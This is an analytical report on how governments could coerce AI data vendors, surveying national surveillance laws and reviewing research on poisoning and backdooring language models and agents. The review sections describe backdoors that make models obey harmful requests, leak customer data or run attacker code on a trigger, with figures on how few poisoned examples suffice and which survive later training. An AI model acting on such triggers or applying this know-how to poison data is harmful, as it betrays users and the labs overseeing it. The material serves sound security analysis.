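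India is the least obvious of the governments that could demand Larkfield's data, because Larkfield keeps no servers there. A search of its Bangalore office might turn up only laptops. But the six administrators can open every specification, task and grader from their desks. An Indian official could argue that section 69 covers their machines and order them to log in. Larkfield's lawyers could reply that the files are in Ireland, under European law, but the administrators would face prison if they refused to log in while the dispute continued. They also could not lawfully warn the lab.

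A government could obtain far less of the product from Manila, though it could obtain the personnel records of 600 people there. A Philippine order for one annotator's work would reveal a few tasks. If supervisors there can export a whole project, the Manila entry needs to be changed.

Some orders would conflict with another country's law. If an American court demanded the Chengdu firm's working files, Larkfield would first have to establish whether it controls them, because the firm is an independent subcontractor, not a subsidiary. If Larkfield does control them, perhaps because the contract makes the files its property, article 36 of China's Data Security Law would still forbid the subcontractor to send them in response to the order without approval from the Chinese authorities. Larkfield can avoid this problem by keeping a full copy in Ireland, and would then also not have to rely on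 the subcontractor's backups.

The table must be dated, and it should be reviewed whenever there is a new shareholder, office, administrator or statute. A change of ownership could alter it most. If a Chinese group bought the Delaware parent, then on Carlsson's reading it could have to instruct its new subsidiary to cooperate with Chinese intelligence. That would extend China's reach from a folder of screenshots to every file Larkfield holds. Governments that screen foreign investment might block the purchase, but the lab would want a contract that lets it leave before they decide.

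## Orders to alter data and pressure outside the law

Most laws that give governments power over a vendor let them read its data. Fewer let them order a company to change its product. Legislators wrote the best-known of these for phone networks, encrypted messages and locked devices, and did not mention training data. These laws also generally require the change to help an agency collect information, which poisoning a model usually does not do. A state that wants to alter data will therefore often have a weaker legal case than one that wants a copy, and may turn to threats, money or a recruited worker instead.

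### Australia

The wording that fits a data vendor most closely is in Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018. It gives agencies three instruments:

- A technical assistance request asks a company for voluntary help and protects it from civil liability if it agrees.
- A technical assistance notice compels help that the company is already able to give.
- A technical capability notice compels the company to build a new ability to help. The attorney-general issues it with another minister's approval, normally after at least 28 days of consultation.

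The Act applies to anyone whose website has even one user in Australia, and to corporations that supply or update software that could run on a computer connected to an Australian network. An RL environment in a Docker container is software, so the Act could cover its maker even if that company has no office in Australia. However, Australia might struggle to enforce a notice abroad.

An agency can demand that a company install software or modify "any of the characteristics of a service", which seems to include changing a task's grader. It can also make the company help conceal a covert operation, but this part of the Act excludes false statements and dishonest conduct. So a vendor might have to keep quiet about a change, but the agency could not use the concealment power to make the vendor sign a certificate that nobody had touched the data.

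The Act's best-known safeguard bars agencies from making a company build a "systemic weakness" into a form of electronic protection, such as encryption or a login system. A weakness is systemic if it affects a whole class of technology, and the ban doesn't cover weaknesses aimed at technology connected with a particular person. The safeguard would probably protect a lab less than its wording suggests. Adding a poisoned example to a dataset doesn't change the encryption, so it may not weaken "electronic protection". Even if it did, the government could argue that a change to one lab's dataset is too targeted to count as systemic.

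The limits on purpose are more useful. A compulsory notice must help police or ASIO, the domestic security agency, with work on serious crime or national security that another law gives them, and it can't replace a warrant. But in 2021 Parliament let federal police seek "data disruption" warrants, which allow them to add, change or delete data to frustrate serious offences. A lab's training run would be an unusual target for such a warrant. Parliament gave the power a five-year life, so its current status needs checking.

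Voluntary requests have looser limits than orders. Australia's foreign intelligence service can make one to serve the country's economic wellbeing, and can ask for kinds of help that the Act doesn't list. If a vendor agreed to alter a lab's data and the lab sued in Australia, the vendor could claim the Act's protection. No published case has tested any of these arguments on training data.

### Britain and the Apple order

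Britain's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* also lets a minister issue a technical capability notice, which can require a company to be able to remove encryption it has applied. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must approve the notice. The company must comply and needs the minister's permission to reveal that the notice exists.

Only postal and telecommunications operators can receive one, but Part 9 of the Act, *Miscellaneous and general provisions*, defines telecommunications operators broadly enough to include providers of services that help people create, manage or store communications. The government's *Communications data code of practice* describes the breadth as intentional and lists cloud services among those covered. A vendor with British annotators who exchange messages and store work on its platform would probably qualify. A vendor that only ships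 finished datasets would have a better argument that it does not.

The best-known notice went to Apple in January 2025. Apple's Advanced Data Protection option encrypts iCloud backups so that only the user can read them. Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data* reports that, on facts a court assumed for the sake of argument, the notice required Apple to maintain a way to disclose backup data for iCloud users anywhere in the world. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, later recorded that the Washington Post broke the story on 7 February. In February Apple withdrew the option from British customers instead of building the access, and in March it challenged the notice.

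American officials objected to the effect on US citizens, and the Home Office issued a second notice that reportedly covered only British users. The tribunal then dismissed Apple's first challenge on 6 October 2025 because circumstances had changed, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*. Apple challenged the newer demand in July 2026, according to Henrys's *Apple launches new legal challenge*. Apple maintains that it has never built a backdoor.

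The tribunal ended part of the secrecy around the notice on 19 November 2026, in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others*. The Home Office had argued that even confirming the notice would damage national security. *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges disagreed and found that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised briefings to newspapers about the notice. The notice's contents remain secret, and the parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

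Digitec's *iCloud backdoor* lists Apple's five grounds of challenge. In the second, which matters most to data vendors, Apple argues that the Act doesn't let the government dictate which security features a company offers its customers. If Apple loses on this ground, the government will have a precedent for ordering changes to a product that many customers use.

Altering training data would still go a step further, because a capability notice exists to support warrants and other authorisations for obtaining information, by interception, hacking or access to communications records. Training a model to fail at chip design would not obtain any information. A hidden behaviour that made the model leak its users' documents would be closer to the wording, but no court has considered such a case.

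The Act also contains a less familiar power, the national security notice. It can require a telecommunications operator in the United Kingdom to take whatever steps the minister considers necessary for national security, including steps that help an intelligence service. A Judicial Commissioner must approve the notice, and its main purpose can't be to require something that needs a warrant. Hacking a lab would need a warrant, but it is much less clear that a vendor would need one to edit its own files before delivery. If it doesn't, a notice could require the vendor to alter training data, and the vendor's conduct would be lawful "for all purposes" under the Act. This reading is based on the text alone, since no public case has tested it.

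### The United States and the 2016 iPhone case

American prosecutors have tried to compel technical changes through the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". In February 2016 a California magistrate judge used the act to order Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone that had belonged to an attacker in the San Bernardino shooting. Apple would have had to write a version of its operating system that allowed unlimited passcode guesses, then sign it so the phone would accept it.

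The government relied on a 1977 Supreme Court decision that a telephone company had to help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. Under that decision, courts consider how closely the company is connected to the case, how heavy the burden on it would be and whether its help is necessary. Apple replied that writing weaker software was a far heavier burden, that Congress had chosen not to require it, and that the government can't compel a company to write code any more than it can compel speech. In another case, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn refused to issue a similar order. The FBI then got into the California phone with outside help and dropped its request, so no higher court settled the question.

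An All Writs order has to support something the court is already entitled to do, such as carry out a search warrant. A judge might order a vendor to plant tracking code in a task file that a suspected criminal was about to open. An order to secretly poison a Chinese lab's data would normally have no court case to support. American intelligence agencies have separate authority for covert action, but it doesn't oblige a private vendor to take part, so they would need the vendor's consent or the help of someone on its staff.

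### China and India

China's National Intelligence Law does not specify what form assistance must take. Under Tanner's broad reading of articles 7 and 14, changing a file for an intelligence officer counts as assistance, as copying one does. Article 12 also lets the intelligence agencies form cooperative relationships with organisations and assign them work. The narrower reading is stronger for alteration than for disclosure, because sabotaging a foreign model is not the collecting and handling of information that article 11 describes. Article 35 of the Data Security Law covers only obtaining data. No published Chinese decision addresses compelled alteration, and a vendor would have few ways to get one.

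China also shapes training data openly. Under its standard for public chatbots, companies are to reject a data source if more than 5 per cent of a sample is illegal or harmful, categories that include political content. A vendor might deliver the same filtered dataset to Chinese and foreign customers to save money. Foreign labs can at least read the standard and ask vendors whether they filtered the data to meet it.

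Section 69 of India's Information Technology Act covers only access to information, so it gives officials little basis for ordering an administrator to rewrite a grader.

### Pressure without an order

A government without a suitable law can still pressure a company by threatening people within its reach. Before Russia's 2021 parliamentary election, officials formally demanded that Apple and Google remove a tactical-voting app made by the opposition leader Alexei Navalny's team. The companies resisted for weeks. They removed the app after officials threatened to prosecute local employees and agents reportedly went to the home of Google's most senior executive in Moscow and gave her 24 hours to comply.

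Relatives can be targets too. In 2023 a New York jury convicted three men over a campaign to make a former Chinese official in New Jersey return to China. The organisers had flown in his elderly father to deliver the message. A government can also threaten a company's licences, tax status or contracts. An American vendor that sells to federal contractors could reasonably fear a supply-chain designation like Anthropic's.

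China's treatment of Capvision is especially relevant because Capvision's business resembles a data vendor's. This expert network connects investors and consultants with paid specialists, much as Mercor finds bankers and doctors to write tasks for labs. In May 2023 Chinese state security officers raided Capvision's offices in several cities. State television accused the company of helping foreign clients obtain state secrets and reported that one of its experts, who worked for a state-owned company, had received a six-year prison sentence. Capvision publicly promised to meet its national security responsibilities.

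No public evidence suggests that Capvision then altered its clients' reports. But officers who raid a company like this can probably learn who its clients are, what they asked and which experts answered. At a data vendor, the equivalent information would be the labs' specifications and the contributors' names. A vendor that asks Chinese chip engineers to write realistic problems could face the same accusation as Capvision.

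China intervened in the sale of Manus after the company had moved to Singapore. Manus makes an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports. It had offices in Beijing and Wuhan before it laid off staff in China and became a Singapore company in 2025. Meta bought it that December for about $2 billion. Press reports in March 2026 said that Chinese officials reviewing the deal had barred the two founders from leaving China. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that Beijing blocked the purchase in April on national security grounds.

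*Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and that the founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back. In August Manus told some users that it would delete data they had created since Meta's purchase, citing unspecified regulatory requirements. By September Manus was independent again under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

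These events show that moving a company's headquarters may not remove a government's leverage over its founders, and that a lab could lose access to a vendor's data when a government unwinds a deal. None of them involved poisoned data. A reviewer should record the countries where a vendor's founders hold citizenship, travel and have family, even if the vendor has closed its offices there.

### Crypto AG and Dual_EC

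Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries, delivered compromised products for years. The CIA and West Germany's intelligence service secretly bought it in 1970 and had it sell many customers machines whose messages they could decrypt. Most employees didn't know. In 1992 Iran jailed one salesman, Hans Bühler, for nine months on suspicion of spying, though he didn't know who owned his employer. The full story came out only in 2020.

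A state could secretly buy a data vendor in the same way and use its honest staff as cover. But poisoning a dataset would be slower and less certain than rigging a machine, which let the CIA read a customer's messages as soon as the customer used it. Poisoned data works only if the lab trains on it and the effect survives.

The second case is Dual_EC, a method for generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. The US National Security Agency (NSA) designed it, and NIST, the American standards agency, approved it in 2006. It uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret number s. Each step outputs most of the x-coordinate of sQ, and the x-coordinate of sP becomes the next s. Anyone who knows a number e for which P = eQ can reconstruct sQ from one output by trying about 65,000 values for the missing 16 bits. Multiplying sQ by e then gives them sP, because e(sQ)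 = s(eQ) = sP. The x-coordinate of sP is the next s, so they can predict every later output.

Two Microsoft researchers pointed out in 2007 that whoever chose P and Q could know e. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the NSA knew it, and NIST withdrew its recommendation of Dual_EC the next year. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening any product.

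A backdoor that one state wants can also become useful to somebody else. The network equipment maker Juniper used Dual_EC too, with its own Q. In 2012 an intruder replaced that Q, apparently to decrypt customers' traffic, and Juniper announced only in 2015 that it had found unauthorised code.

Dual_EC is the closer comparison with poisoned data. Customers could read the whole specification and test the output, but they could not tell how the NSA had picked two of the numbers in it. A lab can likewise open every file and still not know why an expert chose a particular example. The two cases differ once someone suspects tampering, because a little algebra was enough to show how a Dual_EC backdoor would work, and a lab has no such equation for a dataset.

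In neither case did the agencies depend on a legal order. They bought one supplier and reportedly paid another.

A search of public sources up to late November 2026 found no case of a state forcing a vendor to poison training data. The closest known activity bypasses vendors. A pro-Russian network called Pravda has published millions of web articles, and some researchers suspect that its aim is for chatbots to learn from them. The lack of cases is only weak evidence against rare, well-hidden operations, since Crypto AG's owners stayed hidden for decades and the market for post-training data is young. It is better evidence that governments don't routinely force vendors to poison data, because vendors have so many contractors that somebody would probably have talked.

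### When a state would choose an order or a recruit

The obvious choice for a state with no legal power over a vendor is to recruit one of its workers. Saudi Arabia could not order Twitter to identify the kingdom's critics, so in 2014 and 2015 it cultivated two employees, one of whom looked up more than 6,000 accounts. An American jury convicted the other in 2022 after hearing that he had received a luxury watch and hundreds of thousands of dollars. Twitter's management did not know about the recruitment at the time, so it could not have warned anyone.

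A state that wants to alter data has a reason to recruit someone to do it, even if it could issue an order. A government that copies a lab's specifications still has them after the lab finds out, but a lab that discovers altered data can throw it out and retrain the model, which defeats the operation. Altering data therefore requires much longer secrecy, and orders are hard to keep secret because executives, lawyers, engineers and perhaps a judge must know about them. Newspapers reported the British notice to Apple within weeks. A company can also respond to an order by withdrawing the product, as Apple did.

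Recruiting an annotator also has drawbacks for the agency. The annotator can change only the tasks assigned to them, a reviewer may reject the work, and the project may end. The annotator may also take the money and do nothing, and the agency would find this hard to check.

An order makes more sense when the state wants a lot of data or a continuing supply, or when the vendor's checks would catch a lone worker. Managers can tell reviewers to approve a change, and administrators can remove it from the logs. An order also suits a government whose companies have little chance of resisting or going public. In China the two methods can merge. An officer might approach a subcontractor's engineer, mention article 7 and offer to pay, and the engineer would have no safe way to find out whether refusal was allowed.

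These differences change the assessment of Larkfield, the invented vendor in the earlier example. India could order its six Bangalore administrators to hand over files, but it would probably have to pressure or recruit one of them to get a grader altered. The Chengdu subcontractor writes code that Larkfield puts into the finished environment, so it can change the product without seeing any of the lab's secrets. The reviewer should add a column to the table for what a state could alter through each tie, and ask who at Larkfield reads the Chengdu code before delivery.

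## What altered data can do to a model

The effect of training a model on altered data depends on how many examples someone changed, what behaviour they wanted and what training follows. Researchers have studied this by deliberately training models on altered data, mostly models far smaller than the ones leading labs sell.

### How a few examples teach a hidden behaviour

During training, software compares a model's output with the target in each example and adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the difference. A few altered examples among thousands of clean ones would usually have little effect, because the clean ones push the weights the other way. A backdoor avoids this conflict because its examples all contain a trigger that appears nowhere else, so no clean example trains the model to behave normally when the trigger is present. The clean examples still train the model to behave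 normally the rest of the time, so its test scores barely change.

Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues told a copy of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers. The lists contained no German, and every prompt requesting a list mentioned the same user name. A second copy trained only on these lists never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists to the training data, the model answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt mentioned the name, and never otherwise.

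They explain this with a simple regression. Let *a* be how strongly the model links German with the task of writing lists, and *b* how strongly it links German with the name. Every poisoned example contains both the task and the name, so these examples only establish that *a* + *b* = 1. A clean example contains the task without the name and has no connection with German, so it pushes *a* towards 0 and leaves *b* near 1. Without clean examples, the model links German mostly with the task, so the link doesn't show when someone asks about something else.

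The effect still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, even when clean ones are plentiful. The number lists also work only if both copies start from the same weights, which a vendor would rarely have. But Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern without a shared starting point. When they trained Qwen3-8B on 600 answers giving obsolete bird names, at most 10 per cent of its replies to the trigger took on a nineteenth-century persona. Adding 20,000 answers with current bird names raised this to 72 per cent. A lab that tests a vendor's delivery by training on it alone could therefore miss a backdoor that works in the full training mix.

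### The 250-document result

The best-known evidence that a small number of examples can be enough is a study by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest model. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text at random to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. They also varied the amount of clean text for the smaller models and ran every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

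The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. Earlier researchers had usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison than small ones.

Gibberish is a mild effect to plant, and a user would notice it at once. The team chose it because they could measure it without further training. They also trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data.

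The fine-tuning tests are closer to what a vendor supplies. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to obey harmful requests that included a trigger, and did the same to GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. When they taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80 per cent at every dataset size. (The success rate is the share of triggered tests in which the model shows the planted behaviour.)

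The researchers summarised the Llama results in a formula, success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β), where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, an 80 per cent success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. They warn that other formulas could fit the same results. The lab's training settings can matter much more than the amount of clean data. In the German test, cutting the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights, by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

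One poisoned Llama model complied with 96 per cent of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused every harmful request that did not. Its score on an easy science test fell from 95 to 75 per cent, but the score of a model fine-tuned without poisoned data fell further, to 50 per cent, so the drop would not have exposed the backdoor.

### Training data for agents

An agent is a model that takes actions, such as browsing a website or using a company's software. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested several ways to poison an agent, including one in which the attacker poses as a data provider. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 4,000 records of successful customer-service sessions for an online shop. They then added poisoned records in which a trigger led the agent to send the customer's details to an outside server.

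When 100 records were poisoned, or 2.5 per cent of the total, the agent leaked data in 97 per cent of tests. With 80 it did so in 1 per cent, and with 40 it never did. An attacker who poisoned slightly too few records would therefore gain almost nothing. In a web-browsing test with 45,000 records, the attack succeeded 99 per cent of the time with 454 poisoned records, and 225 was the smallest number that had any effect.

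The browsing dataset was 11 times larger, but the minimum number of poisoned records rose only about threefold, from roughly 80 to 225, and the minimum share fell from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. This suggests that an attacker needs somewhat more poisoned records for a larger dataset, but not in proportion to its size, although the comparison is loose because the two tasks also differ.

Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned records, the 3-billion-parameter model leaked data in 47 per cent of tests, while the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters each did so in over 99 per cent. The poisoned models completed about as many tasks as clean ones. But when the team trained the browsing agent to go to an attacker's website instead, it completed only 5 per cent of its tasks, because leaving the page interrupted its work. A backdoor is easier to hide when the model can act on it and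 still finish its task.

The same team also poisoned an environment without directly editing the dataset. They hid instructions in a tool or web page that a stronger "teacher" model used while producing training records for a smaller model. The smaller model followed those instructions in 100 per cent of customer-service tests and 92 per cent of browsing tests, compared with 17 and 41 per cent before this training. A subcontractor that builds only the interface of an environment, like the Chengdu firm in the Larkfield example, might therefore be able to plant a behaviour without seeing any of the training records.

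Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous behaviour: running an attacker's program on the user's computer. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 per cent of it poisoned, and then turned them into agents with clean data. When the trigger was ordinary text that the victim's own computer might supply, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the program at least once in 32 tries for 93 per cent of the test prompts. The figure was 52 per cent for the middle model and 13 per cent for the smallest. A rare string that the attacker has to insert into the agent's input worked for only 10.5 per cent of prompts, even in the largest model. On prompts without a trigger, the models almost never ran the program.

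In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) changed the software and settings files around fifteen finished models so that the software altered the models' answers. This kind of poisoning doesn't involve training data or change the models themselves. A vendor that supplies software could attempt it too, but a lab could fix it by replacing the software, without retraining the models.

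### Human feedback and graded tasks

In RLHF, a lab usually trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, then uses its scores to train the main model. Poisoning the ratings is a less direct attack because they have to change the reward model enough to change the main model. In early work, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr tampered with human feedback so that a single trigger word made the finished model comply with harmful requests of any kind. *GREAT* (2025), a later study, counts theirs among the attacks that required poisoning 1 to 5 per cent of the data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes RLHF as relatively robust. It reports one study that needed to poison at least 5 per cent, which the researchers thought might be impractical, and another that needed only 1 per cent.

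Other work gives lower figures. *SAFER* (2025) cites a study in which altering 0.5 per cent of the data was enough to plant a backdoor through direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of answers without a reward model. It also cites one that manipulated models by reversing 0.3 per cent of the preference labels. But *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis that found an attacker may need to add many poisoned preferences.

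Most of these studies didn't vary the amount of clean data separately from the amount of poison, so they can't show whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters for human feedback. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) summarises results from the PoisonBench benchmark, which showed a log-linear relationship between the poisoned share and the effect. This suggests that the share matters, though a test that varies only the share can't rule out that the number matters too.

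*Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on RL environments that poisons only the tasks and leaves the automatic grader unchanged. The attack used 200 tasks in which a model tended to score better by complying with a harmful request than by refusing. After training on these and 8,000 to 13,000 clean problems in mathematics, science or programming, five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 60 to 76 per cent of requests containing the backdoor trigger, compared with 9 to 25 per cent for the original models. Performance on normal tasks stayed about the same.

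Guo and colleagues say that 200 tasks are enough whatever the size of the dataset, but their largest dataset was less than twice the size of their smallest. More importantly for a lab, a correct grader doesn't make a task safe. A vendor that also controls the grader would have an easier job, because it could give a higher score to the behaviour it wanted.

### What survives later training

Labs usually train a model in several rounds, and later rounds could erase a backdoor, though the evidence is mixed. Souly and colleagues found that 100 corrective examples were enough to bring the success rate of the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30 per cent, and that similar training almost eliminated the one in their 6.9-billion-parameter model. But these examples taught the models to answer German questions in English, so they targeted the behaviour the team had planted. A lab that doesn't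 know what a backdoor does can't target it deliberately, although ordinary safety training may do so by accident if the backdoor makes a model obey harmful requests.

Several other teams measured a backdoor before and after further training on clean data:

| Study | Model | Later training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* | Qwen, 1.7 billion parameters | DPO | Over 90% | No visible effect of the trigger |
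| *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* | Coding agent, 7 billion | Supervised fine-tuning, then RL | 100% | 40% after fine-tuning, 44% after RL |
| *Thought-Transfer* | Reasoning model | Supervised fine-tuning | 81% | 80% |
| *Thought-Transfer* | Reasoning model, separate test | DPO | 60% | 56% |
| Boisvert and colleagues | Customer-service agent, 7 billion | RL | 99.7% | 99.6% |
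| Hu and colleagues | Command-line agent, 4 billion | DPO, then RL | 92.0% | 92.7% |

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) is the most reassuring of these. Its backdoor worked more than 90 per cent of the time only once 2 per cent of the fine-tuning data was poisoned, and DPO training on clean preference data disabled it. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) also poisoned about 2 per cent of the data, in this case the written reasoning that models learn to imitate, but DPO had little effect on the attack.

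The RL results are easier to explain because Boisvert's agent was rewarded for completing a customer's task, which it could do while leaking the customer's details. The training made the agent about 10 percentage points better at its job but never penalised the leak. Any grader that checks only the final result would also miss such a leak.

Attackers can also design backdoors to survive later training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) tested one such backdoor. After all the clean training, it still worked 81 per cent of the time in the 7-billion-parameter agent and 74 per cent in a 3-billion-parameter one. The attacker had supplied 2,500 poisoned records, half of the data in the poisoned stage, so the test favoured the attacker. Boisvert's team also began with very heavy poisoning, 25 or 50 per cent, when they found that backdoors survived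 fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples.

A backdoor can be hard to remove even after it is found. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report on several years of work by IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, describes removing a backdoor without harming normal performance as an unsolved problem. Some of the weakness may remain after an attempt to remove it. A lab that can identify the bad data would probably do better to return to an earlier version of the model and retrain without that data.

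### What an attacker inside a vendor knows

Most research on poisoned pretraining data assumes that the attacker puts text on the web and hopes a lab collects it. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the attacker doesn't know the model's design, the rest of its training data, the format of its conversations, or the tools and instructions it will have after release. The team also keeps all post-training data clean because they regard such data as private and usually safe, an assumption that fails when a state coerces the vendor supplying the data.

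Someone inside a vendor, unlike someone who plants text on the web, knows which lab ordered the data and what the lab wants to improve. The lab has paid for the data and intends to use it, whereas it might filter out a web page or never collect the page at all. Post-training sets are also much smaller than web collections, so each example has more influence. Labs use the vendor's data late in training, which leaves fewer later stages that might erase a planted behaviour.

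The lab's specification gives a vendor many of the details that a web attacker has to guess, including the format, the permitted actions and often the grader. Boisvert's attack depends on knowing which actions the agent's software will accept, because the software rejects any others. Guo's team used substitute models to choose their poisoned tasks, since an attacker may not know the target model. A vendor whose contractors rate outputs from the lab's model could study the target itself.

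The vendor probably can't see what other vendors supply, the order in which the lab uses the data, the learning rate or the safety training that follows. Souly and colleagues mention that adversaries could infiltrate the contractors who produce fine-tuning data, but add that researchers know less about how practical this would be than about poisoning web data.

### Backdoors, worse performance and slanted answers

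A state might just want a rival's model to perform badly. This usually takes more poisoned data than a backdoor does, because the damage has to appear on ordinary inputs, where clean training examples counteract it. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) therefore measures poison as a share of all tokens and tests the model on clean text. A lab would also notice if a vendor's data didn't help, and could stop buying it.

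Proving sabotage would be harder. Preference data is noisy even when everyone is honest, because the questions are difficult, experts are scarce and annotators disagree. A coerced vendor could pass off sabotaged data as poor work, at least for a while. The lab would lose money and time, but it would be unlikely to release a worse model without knowing it.

Slanting a model's answers falls between planting a backdoor and damaging the model generally, and the amount of poisoned data needed depends on how broad the slant is. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a small model treat chosen words or phrases as negative. This is much like a backdoor with a topic as its trigger. A state could use it to slant what a model says about one politician or territory, without anyone having to enter a secret phrase.

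Broader opinions seem harder to plant. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10 per cent of the pairs in a DPO dataset to make models express a negative view of AI. The attack worked in 30 per cent of tests on one model and 7 per cent on another. Both models learned to rank the slanted answer higher in nearly all the poisoned pairs, but they didn't often produce such answers. This may be because DPO teaches a model to compare answers, which is not quite the same as teaching it to write the preferred one.

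Slanted answers reach every user who asks about the topic, so journalists and researchers can find them by asking several models the same question. A backdoor stays hidden until the trigger appears, which suits an operation against a particular organisation. The attacker must get the trigger into the model's input, unless the target's own files already contain it, as in Hu's more successful test.

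### The case that the threat is overstated

The models in these experiments are probably many times smaller than leading labs' models. The largest poisoned model of known size had 32 billion parameters. GPT-3.5 Turbo was also poisoned, but OpenAI has never confirmed its size. Success rose with model size in both Hu's and Boisvert's experiments, and Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which backdoors survived safety training more often in larger models. Leading labs' models might still depart from this trend and be better at ignoring a few strange examples.

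A stronger reason for doubt is that the planted behaviours are simple. Producing gibberish, switching to German, leaking data once and obeying harmful requests are each a single, easily described step. No experiment here taught a model to make subtle mistakes in a task such as chip design while doing good work elsewhere. Souly and colleagues leave open whether complex behaviours need more poison, and a comparison with Hu and colleagues' results suggests that they might. The 250 gibberish documents came to about 420,000 tokens, whereas Hu's 93 per cent result took about 100 million. With 500,000 tokens of poison, Hu's largest model showed some effect, but well short of 93 per cent.

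The way researchers count success also makes some attacks look more effective. In Hu's figure, a prompt counts as a success if the agent runs the program at least once in 32 tries. That makes sense for an attacker who can keep trying, but an attacker with only one chance would succeed less often.

The effect of poisoned data also depends on how the lab trains the model. Labs mix data from many suppliers, discard some of it, and train in stages whose order outsiders don't know. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 later clean examples reduced the backdoor almost to zero. When they put them at the end, the backdoor worked well at a constant learning rate but failed when the rate dropped steadily towards zero. A well-executed attack could therefore fail because of a training setting the lab chose for other reasons.

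These objections make any single attempt less likely to succeed. They are weaker against a state that controls a vendor for years, because it can try again with every order, add more poison and test each model after release. Experiments show that planting simple behaviours is practical on small models, and a lab would be unwise to assume that its own models are immune. The experiments don't yet show that a vendor could reliably plant a complicated behaviour in a leading model.

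### A worked example

Suppose a lab has 400,000 post-training examples, 20,000 of them from one vendor, and a state gets someone at the vendor to alter 250. The altered examples make up 1.25 per cent of the vendor's delivery and 0.0625 per cent of the whole set.

If success depends on the number of poisoned examples, 250 could be more than enough. The formula for Llama gives about 34 poisoned examples for 80 per cent success in a dataset of 400,000, although that is four times larger than any dataset in the test. Other attacks needed more poisoned examples. Boisvert's browsing agent needed 225 records before it showed any effect. When Clarke's team repeated the bird-name test on a 4-billion-parameter model with 100 poisoned examples instead of 600, the share of replies in the old-fashioned persona fell from 77 to 8 per cent.

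If an attack's success depends on the share of examples altered, 250 is far too few. One per cent of the full dataset would be 4,000 examples, or a fifth of the vendor's delivery, and five per cent would be 20,000, its entire delivery. An attacker who needed that many would have to control the whole company, and the lab would have a much better chance of noticing.

Several assumptions decide which calculation is closer:

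- **Type of data.** The evidence for a small count comes mainly from supervised examples. For preference data, most of the figures are shares, and they run from 0.3 per cent to 10 per cent.
- **Repetition.** Guo's models made eight attempts at each task in each of five passes through the data, so 200 poisoned tasks produced about 8,000 attempts. An example that the model sees only once has much less influence.
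- **Mixing.** The fine-tuning results assume that the lab shuffles the poison through the whole dataset. If the lab trains on this vendor's data first, the other 380,000 examples might erase the backdoor.
- **Filtering.** If the lab discards 40 per cent of the delivery at random, about 150 altered examples remain. If its filter favours polished work, more of them may get through.
- **Behaviour.** The small counts apply to a simple action with a distinctive trigger. Nobody knows the number for a complex one.

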